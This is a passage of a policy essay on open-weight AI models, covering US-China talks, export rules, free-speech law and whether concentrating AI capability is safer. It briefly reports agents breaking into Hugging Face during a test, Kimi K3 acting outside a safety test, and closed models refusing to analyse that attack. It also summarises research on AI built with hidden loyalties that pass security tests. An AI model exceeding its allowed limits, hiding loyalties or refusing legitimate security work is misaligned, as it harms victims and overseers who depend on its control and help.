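Beijing can stop a release without the catalogue. Webster says the government certainly has this ability, so it must have considered the releases up to Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. In mid-August he asked whether officials would also accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. About two weeks later Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at hacking, and nobody stopped it.

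The Chinese government has strong reasons to keep allowing such releases. Cheung and Wang point out that published weights let Chinese chip makers adapt their products to the models, and let the government and the military run models offline on classified data. Webster adds that Chinese officials may expect American developers to encounter any new danger first, which would give the officials time to block the next Chinese release. This would work only if the danger became visible in a closed American model within a few months and its developer told others.

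### Free speech and other objections

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that the amendment protects weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads code, although researchers do study them.

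Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes restrict what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function and not the ideas it expressed. A general requirement to get permission before publishing would still be hard to defend. A duty to test the most capable models and report the results would probably be easier to defend if it came with a short deadline for the government to act and a right to go to court. The Center for American Progress also wants judicial review and mandatory disclosure for any government restriction on a model, open or closed.

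A second objection is that rules would hurt domestic developers. An article in Just Security criticises a proposal to restrict American companies' open-weight releases, arguing that controls delay competitors but don't by themselves produce scientific breakthroughs. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, is also concerned about users' access to open-weight models, and on December 2 it cited lower AI costs among their benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

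The objection is strong against a rule that applies only to American companies. Amazon's Ergo scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Amazon would lose customers by holding it back while a stronger model stayed online. But exempting all open models also disadvantages American companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could boost Chinese open-source companies, since American closed models go through a review and Chinese open ones don't. Tech Policy Press would require every model sold in the United States, foreign or domestic, to meet the same safety rules. Zhipu might accept a test to keep its American customers, but a developer that didn't need the American market could ignore it.

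Critics also argue that rules restrain only those who obey them. This is a serious problem for rules about using a model, because criminals can ignore them. But rules about publishing a model apply to about ten large developers with known addresses, staff and investors, none of which can easily hide the release of a leading model. Whether these developers obey depends mainly on whether their own governments want them to.

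### When one country restricts and another does not

The effect of a national rule depends on which country's developers currently publish the strongest open models. If the United States alone stopped its developers from publishing model weights, the best open model would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, so attackers would lose nothing. American companies that wanted an open model would have to rely even more on Chinese ones.

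If China alone had stopped its developers from releasing open models this autumn, the best open model would probably have been Ergo. On Raschka's measure, Ergo matches closed models from early June, while Kimi K3.1 Pro matches those from early September. A Chinese restriction would therefore have set the open frontier back by about twelve weeks. The setback would probably grow over time, because many large American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones. But American developers would gain customers and have more reason to publish their models.

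A European restriction would achieve less than either. Meta's licences for some Llama models already excluded companies based in the EU, but the files remained easy to download. The exclusion kept law-abiding European companies from using the models without stopping hackers anywhere from using them against those companies.

If the United States and China both stopped their developers, the open frontier would fall back much further, at least at first. France's Mistral, or a new developer in any country willing to host one, could then become the leading publisher. Many countries could get enough chips to train a model like Kimi K2.5, so the two governments would eventually need others to join them.

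## Agreements between the United States, China and other states

The leading closed developers are American and most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly every developer near the frontier. In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open weights would be an unusually promising subject to start with.

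### The case for starting with open weights

Loke and Casper think the US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear what criminals and other non-state actors could do with open models, which cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, for example, yet 41 percent of the models people download from the site come from Chinese companies.

The US and Chinese governments both want open models to succeed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses them, and they are central to China's industrial strategy. A disaster involving one open model could turn the public in both countries against all of them, so both governments have an interest in preventing one. Because anyone can download the weights, each government can test the other country's open models without having to trust its claims about them.

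Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of American and Chinese technical and policy experts. The group could later write shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps agree on "red lines" (limits on ability or risk) for closed models too. Loke and Casper warn that either government might be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

### Do both sides fear the same thing?

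Chinese officials worry about AI misuse. In October, the commerce ministry said its proposed export controls were partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI, including systems that write and modify malware on their own, AsiaOne reported. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI and also encouraged open source, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

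But Chinese officials may worry less than Loke and Casper suppose. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little for China's security. He argued that most people lack the compute to run them at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the compute, already has stronger models. His argument is reasonable for a large campaign by a foreign state but less convincing for a small criminal group, since GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits for about $1,000 per release. Still, if Chinese officials agree with him, they will see little reason to withhold a model's weights.

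American officials fear misuse too, but they often describe it as a threat from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that sees misuse this way will probably want restrictions on Chinese models before a common standard.

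Both countries value open models, but each government mainly wants its own country's models to succeed. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models, according to Sharma. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, praises open weights for driving "American sovereignty and prosperity". But the annual US defence bill of December 2025 had ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The two governments could still agree on a standard that both countries' models can meet, but each will be suspicious of a test that only its own models fail.

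### Checking a published model

The claim about checking is the strongest. Chinese testers could examine an American open model just as CAISI examined GLM-5.2, on their own computers and with secret questions. If the two governments get different results, they can exchange some questions and rerun them on the same model file. A ban on publishing certain models would be even easier to monitor, because publication is a public act.

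However, these checks come after the release. The two governments could ask developers to hand over the weights a few weeks earlier. An open-weight developer would lose much less by this than a closed one, since it is about to give the weights away. But if the testers found the model too dangerous to publish, a rival government would have a copy that almost nobody else had. Moonshot might instead accept American testers on its own servers, but they would then lose some of the independence that makes open weights easy to check.

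A standard for open models would also affect the two countries unequally. It would apply to China's strongest known model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only to American models such as Ergo, which are well behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Chinese negotiators could fairly object that they were being asked to limit their best models while the Americans limited only weaker ones. Hedlin hopes the two countries' commitments would be comparable, but that depends on American companies publishing the weights of their frontier models, which they don't do. Otherwise the standard would have to cover closed models too, which would remove much of the convenience of starting with open weights.

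### What restraint would cost China

Open weights help China compensate for its shortage of compute, because other people improve Chinese developers' models and run them on their own machines. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much compute as the United States. Epoch AI's figures for the years since 2022 suggest the share was about 14 percent. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

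Published weights also let Chinese chip makers adapt their products to the models, which can make up for some of their chips' disadvantage. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in the spring.

China's open models may also bring it influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept China's technical standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". But Sharma thinks other countries' dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter doesn't depend on any one supplier. So if China agreed to restrict its open models now, it would be giving up possible future influence more than influence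 it already has.

American companies have fewer of these reasons to publish, so China would lose more from the same restriction. It would lose nearly all of these benefits if the two governments agreed to stop developers from publishing strong models, but almost none if they agreed to make developers filter dangerous biology out of the training data, because chip makers can adapt their products to a filtered model just as well and foreign ministries have no use for the missing knowledge. Loke and Casper's proposal is therefore much more realistic as a plan for common filtering and testing than as a way to keep weights private.

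Chinese developers don't all share these interests either. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba now does the same with its strongest model. Such companies might welcome a limit on what their open competitors can publish.

### The quarrel over distillation

The US government also objects to how Chinese companies make some of these models. Around the time of the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that Chinese organisations were stealing American companies' most advanced AI in "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware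 of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

Distillation and open weights each make the dispute over the other worse. If a Chinese company copies some of an American model's ability and keeps the result to itself, only that company gains, but if it publishes the weights, the American company's other competitors can download that ability too. An American official who regards Kimi K3 as partly stolen will also be reluctant to sign a standard that treats it as a safe and legitimate product.

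A promise to stop distilling would be hard to verify. Testers can't reliably tell from a published model's weights whose answers it learned from, though they can measure how well it hacks. Chinese negotiators may also see a ban on distillation as a way to keep their companies behind. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to safety measures that could stop it from catching up. American companies can reduce the problem on their own by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, so it would make sense to leave distillation out of a first safety agreement. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects that the two sides could take it up in later meetings, once they trust each other more.

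### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November:

| Date | Place | Announced result on AI | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13–15 | Beijing | Interest in a dialogue, not yet formal | Misuse of open-source tools reportedly on the agenda |
| Late September | Washington | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Not in either government's wording |
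| November 19 | Shenzhen | Humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI | No announced result |

Reports on the September summit seem to contradict each other. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House published the announcement late on September 25, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published a matching statement the next day.

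*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and Chinese texts. In both, the two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The texts differ only in details. For example, the White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version still uses "AI".

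Both governments publicly committed to the dialogue and the incident channel, a firmer commitment than the first reports suggested, but they did not commit to any limit on AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's announcement does not define an incident. By November 17 the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

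The next round of the dialogue was due in November. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would be the natural place to discuss open weights, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. But the discussion would be awkward for Washington, since its own review apparently leaves out open models.

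After the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent presented the pledge on military decisions as a major achievement. In AsiaOne's account, he mentioned no result on testing or the incident channel. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump also spoke against global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

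Open weights have come close to the agenda this year, but there is no public confirmation that they were on it. The American press reported the May item, but neither government confirmed it. Before the September summit, American negotiators reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Both problems involve both open and closed models.

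### What an alert can do about an open model

The incident channel suits closed models better than open-weight ones. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, OpenAI could have stopped them, and Washington could have told Beijing that the attack was an accident. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has also acted outside the limits of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

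When someone attacks with a downloaded model, the government of the country where it was developed usually knows no more than the victim does. That government can't stop the attack or vouch that it was unintended. It could still send a useful warning earlier, when a developer's tests show that a model due for release has a dangerous new ability. The warning would give the other country's software makers a few weeks to prepare, but only if both governments count a test result as an incident.

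Past crisis channels give some reason to doubt that an alert system would work. Lim and Kok recall that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, arguing that an alert system requires only that both sides admit they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other. That is probably true of setting up a system, but using it is harder, because a government that reports a dangerous Chinese or American model may give its rival an argument for banning that model.

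### Access in return for restraint

Each government would have to offer the other something to get more than an exchange of views. The best-known model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think this help was an important reason so few did, along with others such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. They also note a worry that civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology.

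Their paper, a 2022 draft, examines whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race between two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period of the model, each state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. One of the discoveries will be a "transformative" AI that gives whichever state reaches it first a lasting advantage, but nobody knows in advance which discovery that will be.

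Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard keeps advancing but stays the same distance behind. It saves the cost of research, the leader is sure to finish first, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either side breaks the bargain, they race from then on.

The leader cannot keep the laggard out of the race with payments alone. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If it pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses. Shared discoveries solve the problem because they keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

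In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader and the laggard both want the bargain only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race, because it will probably win without sharing anything. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", and it appears when the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable in themselves. When discoveries are less valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race.

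Nobody can convert the measured lag of four to ten months into the model's units. But if open releases and distillation help Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, they should make the United States more interested in a bargain and China less so. In their Shenzhen speeches, Xi asked for coordination and Trump resisted rules, which suggests the opposite. The speeches are weak evidence, because Xi did not offer to stop Chinese research and Trump may believe that the American lead is safe.

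### What free weights leave to trade

An agreement in which the country leading in AI shares its models in return for a lagging country's compliance works only if the leader can stop sharing when the other side cheats. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't threaten to withhold them, so that model no longer provides leverage in a negotiation.

Distillation threatens the United States' bargaining position more than the release of open-weight models does, because US companies have kept their best models closed. If Chinese developers can already obtain much of a closed model's ability by training on the outputs of its public service, they will give up little in return for official access. The US government therefore has a reason to protect closed models from distillation, even if it hopes to share them one day.

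Chips would be the most obvious thing to offer China. But Stanciuc reports that Greer said the September talks excluded export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. In terms of Stafford and Trager's model, delivered chips also resemble a concession made in advance, since China could keep them and still race. Rented computing power would be closer to shared knowledge because the supplier can cut it off. But in November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

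Washington could also offer Chinese developers access to American customers. During the summer it considered making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. It could instead promise not to hold hosts liable if a model's developer filters the training data and lets the model be tested before publication. The United States could withdraw this promise at any time, and access to customers would give China less help in the AI race than chips would. Zhipu, which wants American customers, might well accept such terms.

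China can't trade access to its strongest open models because its developers have already released them, but it can offer future restraint, such as a promise to filter or delay the next model. That promise is valuable to Washington as long as Chinese developers keep publishing better models than American developers do.

### Why other states might refuse

Many other governments now depend on models that American and Chinese companies publish. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, CNAS's Sovereign AI Index lists 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and the models they build on include Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, built a recent model on Qwen.

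These governments want to decide for themselves how they use AI, and a closed service doesn't allow that. In June, for example, a US order cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Zhang and Xu Lei argued in an article the same month that even a closed model from a domestic company leaves its users exposed, because the owner can end the service at any time. According to Sharma, Malaysian officials have described Chinese open models as "something you can control".

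If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing strong models, a ministry that runs Qwen could keep its copy but would get no better one. For newer abilities, it would have to buy access from an American or Chinese company, on terms that the two governments could change together. From the ministry's point of view, the only two large suppliers would have agreed to stop competing for its business. It might prefer to support Mistral or pay for a model of its own, and either choice could weaken the agreement.

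China would also disappoint its partners if it agreed with the United States to withhold its next open models. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to provide development finance, but the new organisation mainly provides access to models. It would be hard for China to recruit members with open models and then withhold the next ones.

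Some governments already have reason to worry about losing access to new Chinese open-weight models. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw China's draft export controls from that month as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open weights, and he discussed what this would mean for other countries. The draft treats open-source exports leniently, so Beijing still mostly permits open releases. But a government that has built its public services on Qwen can't be sure that Alibaba will publish the next version, and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed only a month after the draft.

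### Why they might join a wider agreement

The same dependence gives these states a reason to want rules, if they help write them. They need future models more than the ones they already have, and an agreement could make the supply of future models more predictable. Their hospitals and power companies also face attackers who use the same open models, and often have fewer specialists to defend them.

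A wider agreement could therefore resemble the nuclear bargain. Member states would require hosting companies to watch for attacks, report serious incidents and refuse to host models that fail a common test. In return, the states would get help with defence and continued access to tested models.

Open-weight models make access to closed models a weaker reward for joining an agreement, because states that don't join can download the open ones. If the United States offers members access to closed models that are *m* months old, and open models match closed ones after *L* months, members are only *L* − *m* months ahead of other states. With access after three months and a lag of four to ten months, that advantage is one to seven months. Access to closed models more than *L* months old would be worth very little, particularly to governments that want to run a model on their own machines.

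The reward would have to be mainly things that nobody can download, such as computing time, engineers who adapt models to local languages, and early access to closed models for a country's network defenders. Many governments would value these more than the weights. Sharma points out that weights are of little use without the more expensive resources that support them, and that African governments' AI projects already rely heavily on American cloud services and grants.

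Neither the United States nor China is offering this yet. China has an organisation with 29 members but has less compute than the United States, which rejects what Kratsios called "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Other governments can spread their risk, as Southeast Asian developers do when they build regional models on both American and Chinese ones. This protects them if one supplier stops publishing model weights, but not if both do.

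## Whether concentrating capability in fewer hands would be better

If the United States and China agreed to stop their developers from publishing strong models, those developers would still build the models and sell access to them. Everyone else would have to rely on a few companies and two governments to behave well. People who favour this arrangement accept that because they expect a small group to agree on safety more easily than a large one.

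### The argument for fewer holders

Gan's model of competing labs supports the case for concentration. A single lab would have no rivals to beat and would take the whole hazard into account, so it would develop AI at the pace competing labs would choose if they coordinated, without having to negotiate with anyone. Governments would also have only one company to inspect.

But the only danger in Gan's model is a catastrophe that ruins the labs too, which a monopolist has a strong incentive to avoid. A monopolist has much less incentive to avoid harm that falls only on other people, and it might gain a great deal by using its AI against them.

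*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to go along, and those people can refuse. With sufficiently advanced AI, leaders could replace them with systems that obey only the leaders. The head of an AI project could also build systems with a hidden loyalty, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were powerful enough to take over.

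Open weights help most against exclusive access because they give other people similar abilities, though only after four to ten months. That delay could matter more if AI sped up the leaders' research. If their research went three times as fast, a six-month lag would equal eighteen months of progress at the old pace. Outsiders can also inspect open weights for hidden loyalties, but they might miss a well-hidden one.

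Open weights could make it easier for a government to replace people with obedient AI, because a closed developer can refuse the government's request. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's refusal was a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon could turn to other companies. But a government that has downloaded a capable model doesn't need the developer's consent at all, and it can train away the model's own refusals.

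Companies could also abuse their position in more ordinary ways. Suppose the closed developers agreed that any model above a certain level of ability must stay behind a monitored service. This would limit misuse, but it would also rid them of competitors who give their models away. Outsiders couldn't tell from the rule which purpose mattered more, but a safety motive would be more believable if the developers also delayed their own products than if the rule cost only other companies money.

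### Can anyone keep the number small?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against trying to concentrate AI capability in fewer hands. They call this approach nonproliferation, and it includes chip export controls, licences for powerful models and bans on open weights. They accept that it would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI were about to become superintelligent, but they expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies. They also say nonproliferation would require "unprecedented levels of international coordination", because so many organisations already know how to build capable models.

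Governments would first have to coordinate to keep capability in few hands, which is a serious problem for the claim that concentrating it would make coordination easier. About 2,000 chips are enough to train a model like Kimi K2.5, so many countries would have to take part. The claim is more convincing for the largest systems, which take tens of thousands of chips to train.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think concentration makes failures worse. If many applications rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. A society that counts on a few companies to restrict access to a capability will be less prepared if someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a similar model.

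*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which nuclear nonproliferation could rely on controlling. It estimates that withholding models gains a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and it might keep adding powers as the technology improved. The paper favours investing in resilience instead, such as stronger defences for schools and hospitals and better screening of DNA orders.

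Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is stronger for hacking than for biology. In 2025 they expected automated flaw-finding to favour defenders. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 counts against that prediction, at least in the short run, but the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, which supports their case. On biology, Kapoor and Narayanan rightly point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that defences against bioterrorism work whether or not the attacker used AI. But those defences take years to build, and governments have been slow to pay for them.

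The two also concede that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They cautiously recommend open releases for now and want governments to be ready to change course. Much of their disagreement with those who favour concentration is therefore about what AI will become.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Companies publicly argued over the same question in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and US officials began considering a ban on Chinese open models. On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which later grew to about 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

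The signatories argue that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect open weights to increase competition, from chips to applications, and to keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They concede that developers can't control a model once it is published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't say how capable a model must be before its developer should keep it closed.

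Dario Amodei replied on July 27 in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because most of those likely to cause harm are not legitimate American businesses.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether the model's weights are public. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and badly aligned models, and he thinks open weights may add to these risks because nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. He wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety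 tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But they expect broad access to help defenders, while he thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more from it. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can show whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not how fast governments would build defences or what a few companies would do with exclusive access.

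Amodei mainly fears concentrated power in the hands of a foreign state. His remedy is to keep the United States ahead, which leaves power concentrated there. His reply doesn't discuss how the American government or Anthropic might abuse that power, though he discusses both dangers in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

An article from the think tank CEPA describes the two positions as not far apart, since both sides reject a ban. They were close on the policy Washington was considering that summer, but they would probably disagree much more about a model that failed a safety test, because mandatory testing achieves little if the developer can publish the weights anyway.

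Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Replit, a signatory that builds software on other companies' models, gets cheaper ones (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). All the model developers among the first 25 signatories already published weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. The full list also includes Mozilla, Hugging Face and Lambert's Interconnects, which all publish research on open models.

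Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold, and both were preparing to go public. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that successful open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce both companies' margins. OpenAI signed anyway, so a company's business model doesn't fully predict its position. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried more about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

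White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's favour, its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models that he acknowledged would have protected American AI companies from competition. But the controls he supports on chips and distillation would mainly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nearly everyone in the debate had something to gain, so checking their claims, starting with the claim that open weights spread power, is more useful than questioning their motives.

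### How far open weights spread power

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access to the same model, but the number of copies they can run depends on how many chips they have. Kimi K3 needs 24 chips, so a university with 24 can run one copy and a cloud company with 240,000 can run 10,000. If AI agents do the work of employees, the company's workforce is 10,000 times as large as the university's. Most of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States, so the capacity to run many copies is very unevenly distributed.

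The leading companies also have models they haven't released, as Anthropic did in the weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Open-weight models don't give others that advantage.

Releasing open-weight models can also concentrate power, weakening one company's dominance while strengthening another's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a company whose open model becomes an industry standard can use the community's improvements for free and recruit people who already know its technology. According to Just Security, the country whose models others build on is likely to gain lasting influence over standards and security.

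The *International AI Safety Report* considers open weights more likely to increase competition among companies that build applications than among model developers, where the effect is uncertain. Application builders get a model they could not afford to train. The report cites an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced €65–95 billion in economic benefits, and suggests that open models might have a similar effect.

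Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, help explain why application builders gain more. In their model, a developer chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1, and a specialist company then fine-tunes the model. The specialist improves its performance by

ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

Here δ determines how much of the revenue the developer keeps if its model is closed, and *c* is the cost of running the model relative to revenue. If δ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, raising openness from 0.1 to 1 increases the specialist's improvement about eighteen-fold, from 0.03 to 0.50.

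The developer of a strong model still tends to keep it closed, because it can earn plenty without a specialist's help. Suppose a government penalises developers whose models are less open than a threshold θ. The penalty that makes a developer indifferent between complying and staying closed is

θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀]

where α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning, and ε is the developer's reputational gain from openness. With the same δ and *c*, a threshold of 0.5 and an ε of 0.15, a model that starts five times as strong needs nearly five times the penalty. Rules that reward openness therefore have the least effect on the strongest models, which matter most for the concentration of power.

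Qiu and colleagues include only one developer, but *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a competitor. In its analysis, a developer may charge a low fee at first so that a business customer gains experience with its AI model and stays. Openness makes the AI model easier to adapt, but some of what the developer discloses also helps the customer switch to the competitor. If a law requires full openness, the developer may stop trying to keep the customer and charge a high fee from the start. The customer then invests less in adapting the AI model, and total welfare can fall. This "openness trap" can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other AI models.

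Developers can also change their minds about publishing weights. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. Neither economic model includes misuse or political power, so a policy that raises welfare in them could still be dangerous.

Open weights do much more to spread the ability to build on AI than the ability to lead its development. That has some political value, because a newspaper or an opposition party can run a model that the government can't switch off. But it offers little protection against a government or company that has much better unreleased models and most of the chips.

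### Arrangements between open and closed

Several arrangements would let more people benefit from a model without giving up all control over it:

| Arrangement | What it keeps of openness | What it keeps of control | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service for the public | Anyone can use the model | The operator can refuse requests, ban users and withdraw the model | The operator, or a government that gives it orders |
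| Access for vetted defenders and researchers | Some outsiders can use or study the model | The developer can limit and end access | Whoever chooses the members |
| Publishing a model without its dangerous abilities | Anyone can download and alter the rest | The dangerous part stays private | Whoever holds the full version |
| Public or multinational developer | Several governments or the public have a say | The owners decide together what to release | Owners who act together against outsiders |

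A monitored service works well for most everyday users, but it leaves them dependent on the operator's judgement. For example, closed models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. An operator could reduce such failures by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them, but this wouldn't protect foreign customers from another order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June.

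Vetted access could help the people who most need a capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts such as Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the capacity to defend themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share frontier systems with several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Who gets access should depend on the danger, because software makers can fix flaws, but legislators, courts and independent auditors are better placed to notice a government or company abusing its AI.

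Publishing only the harmless part of a model would preserve most of the benefits of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* describes "retrieval models", which let developers separate safe and unsafe capabilities, but these models are inflexible and need access to the source data. Filtering the training data is more practical today, at least for biology.

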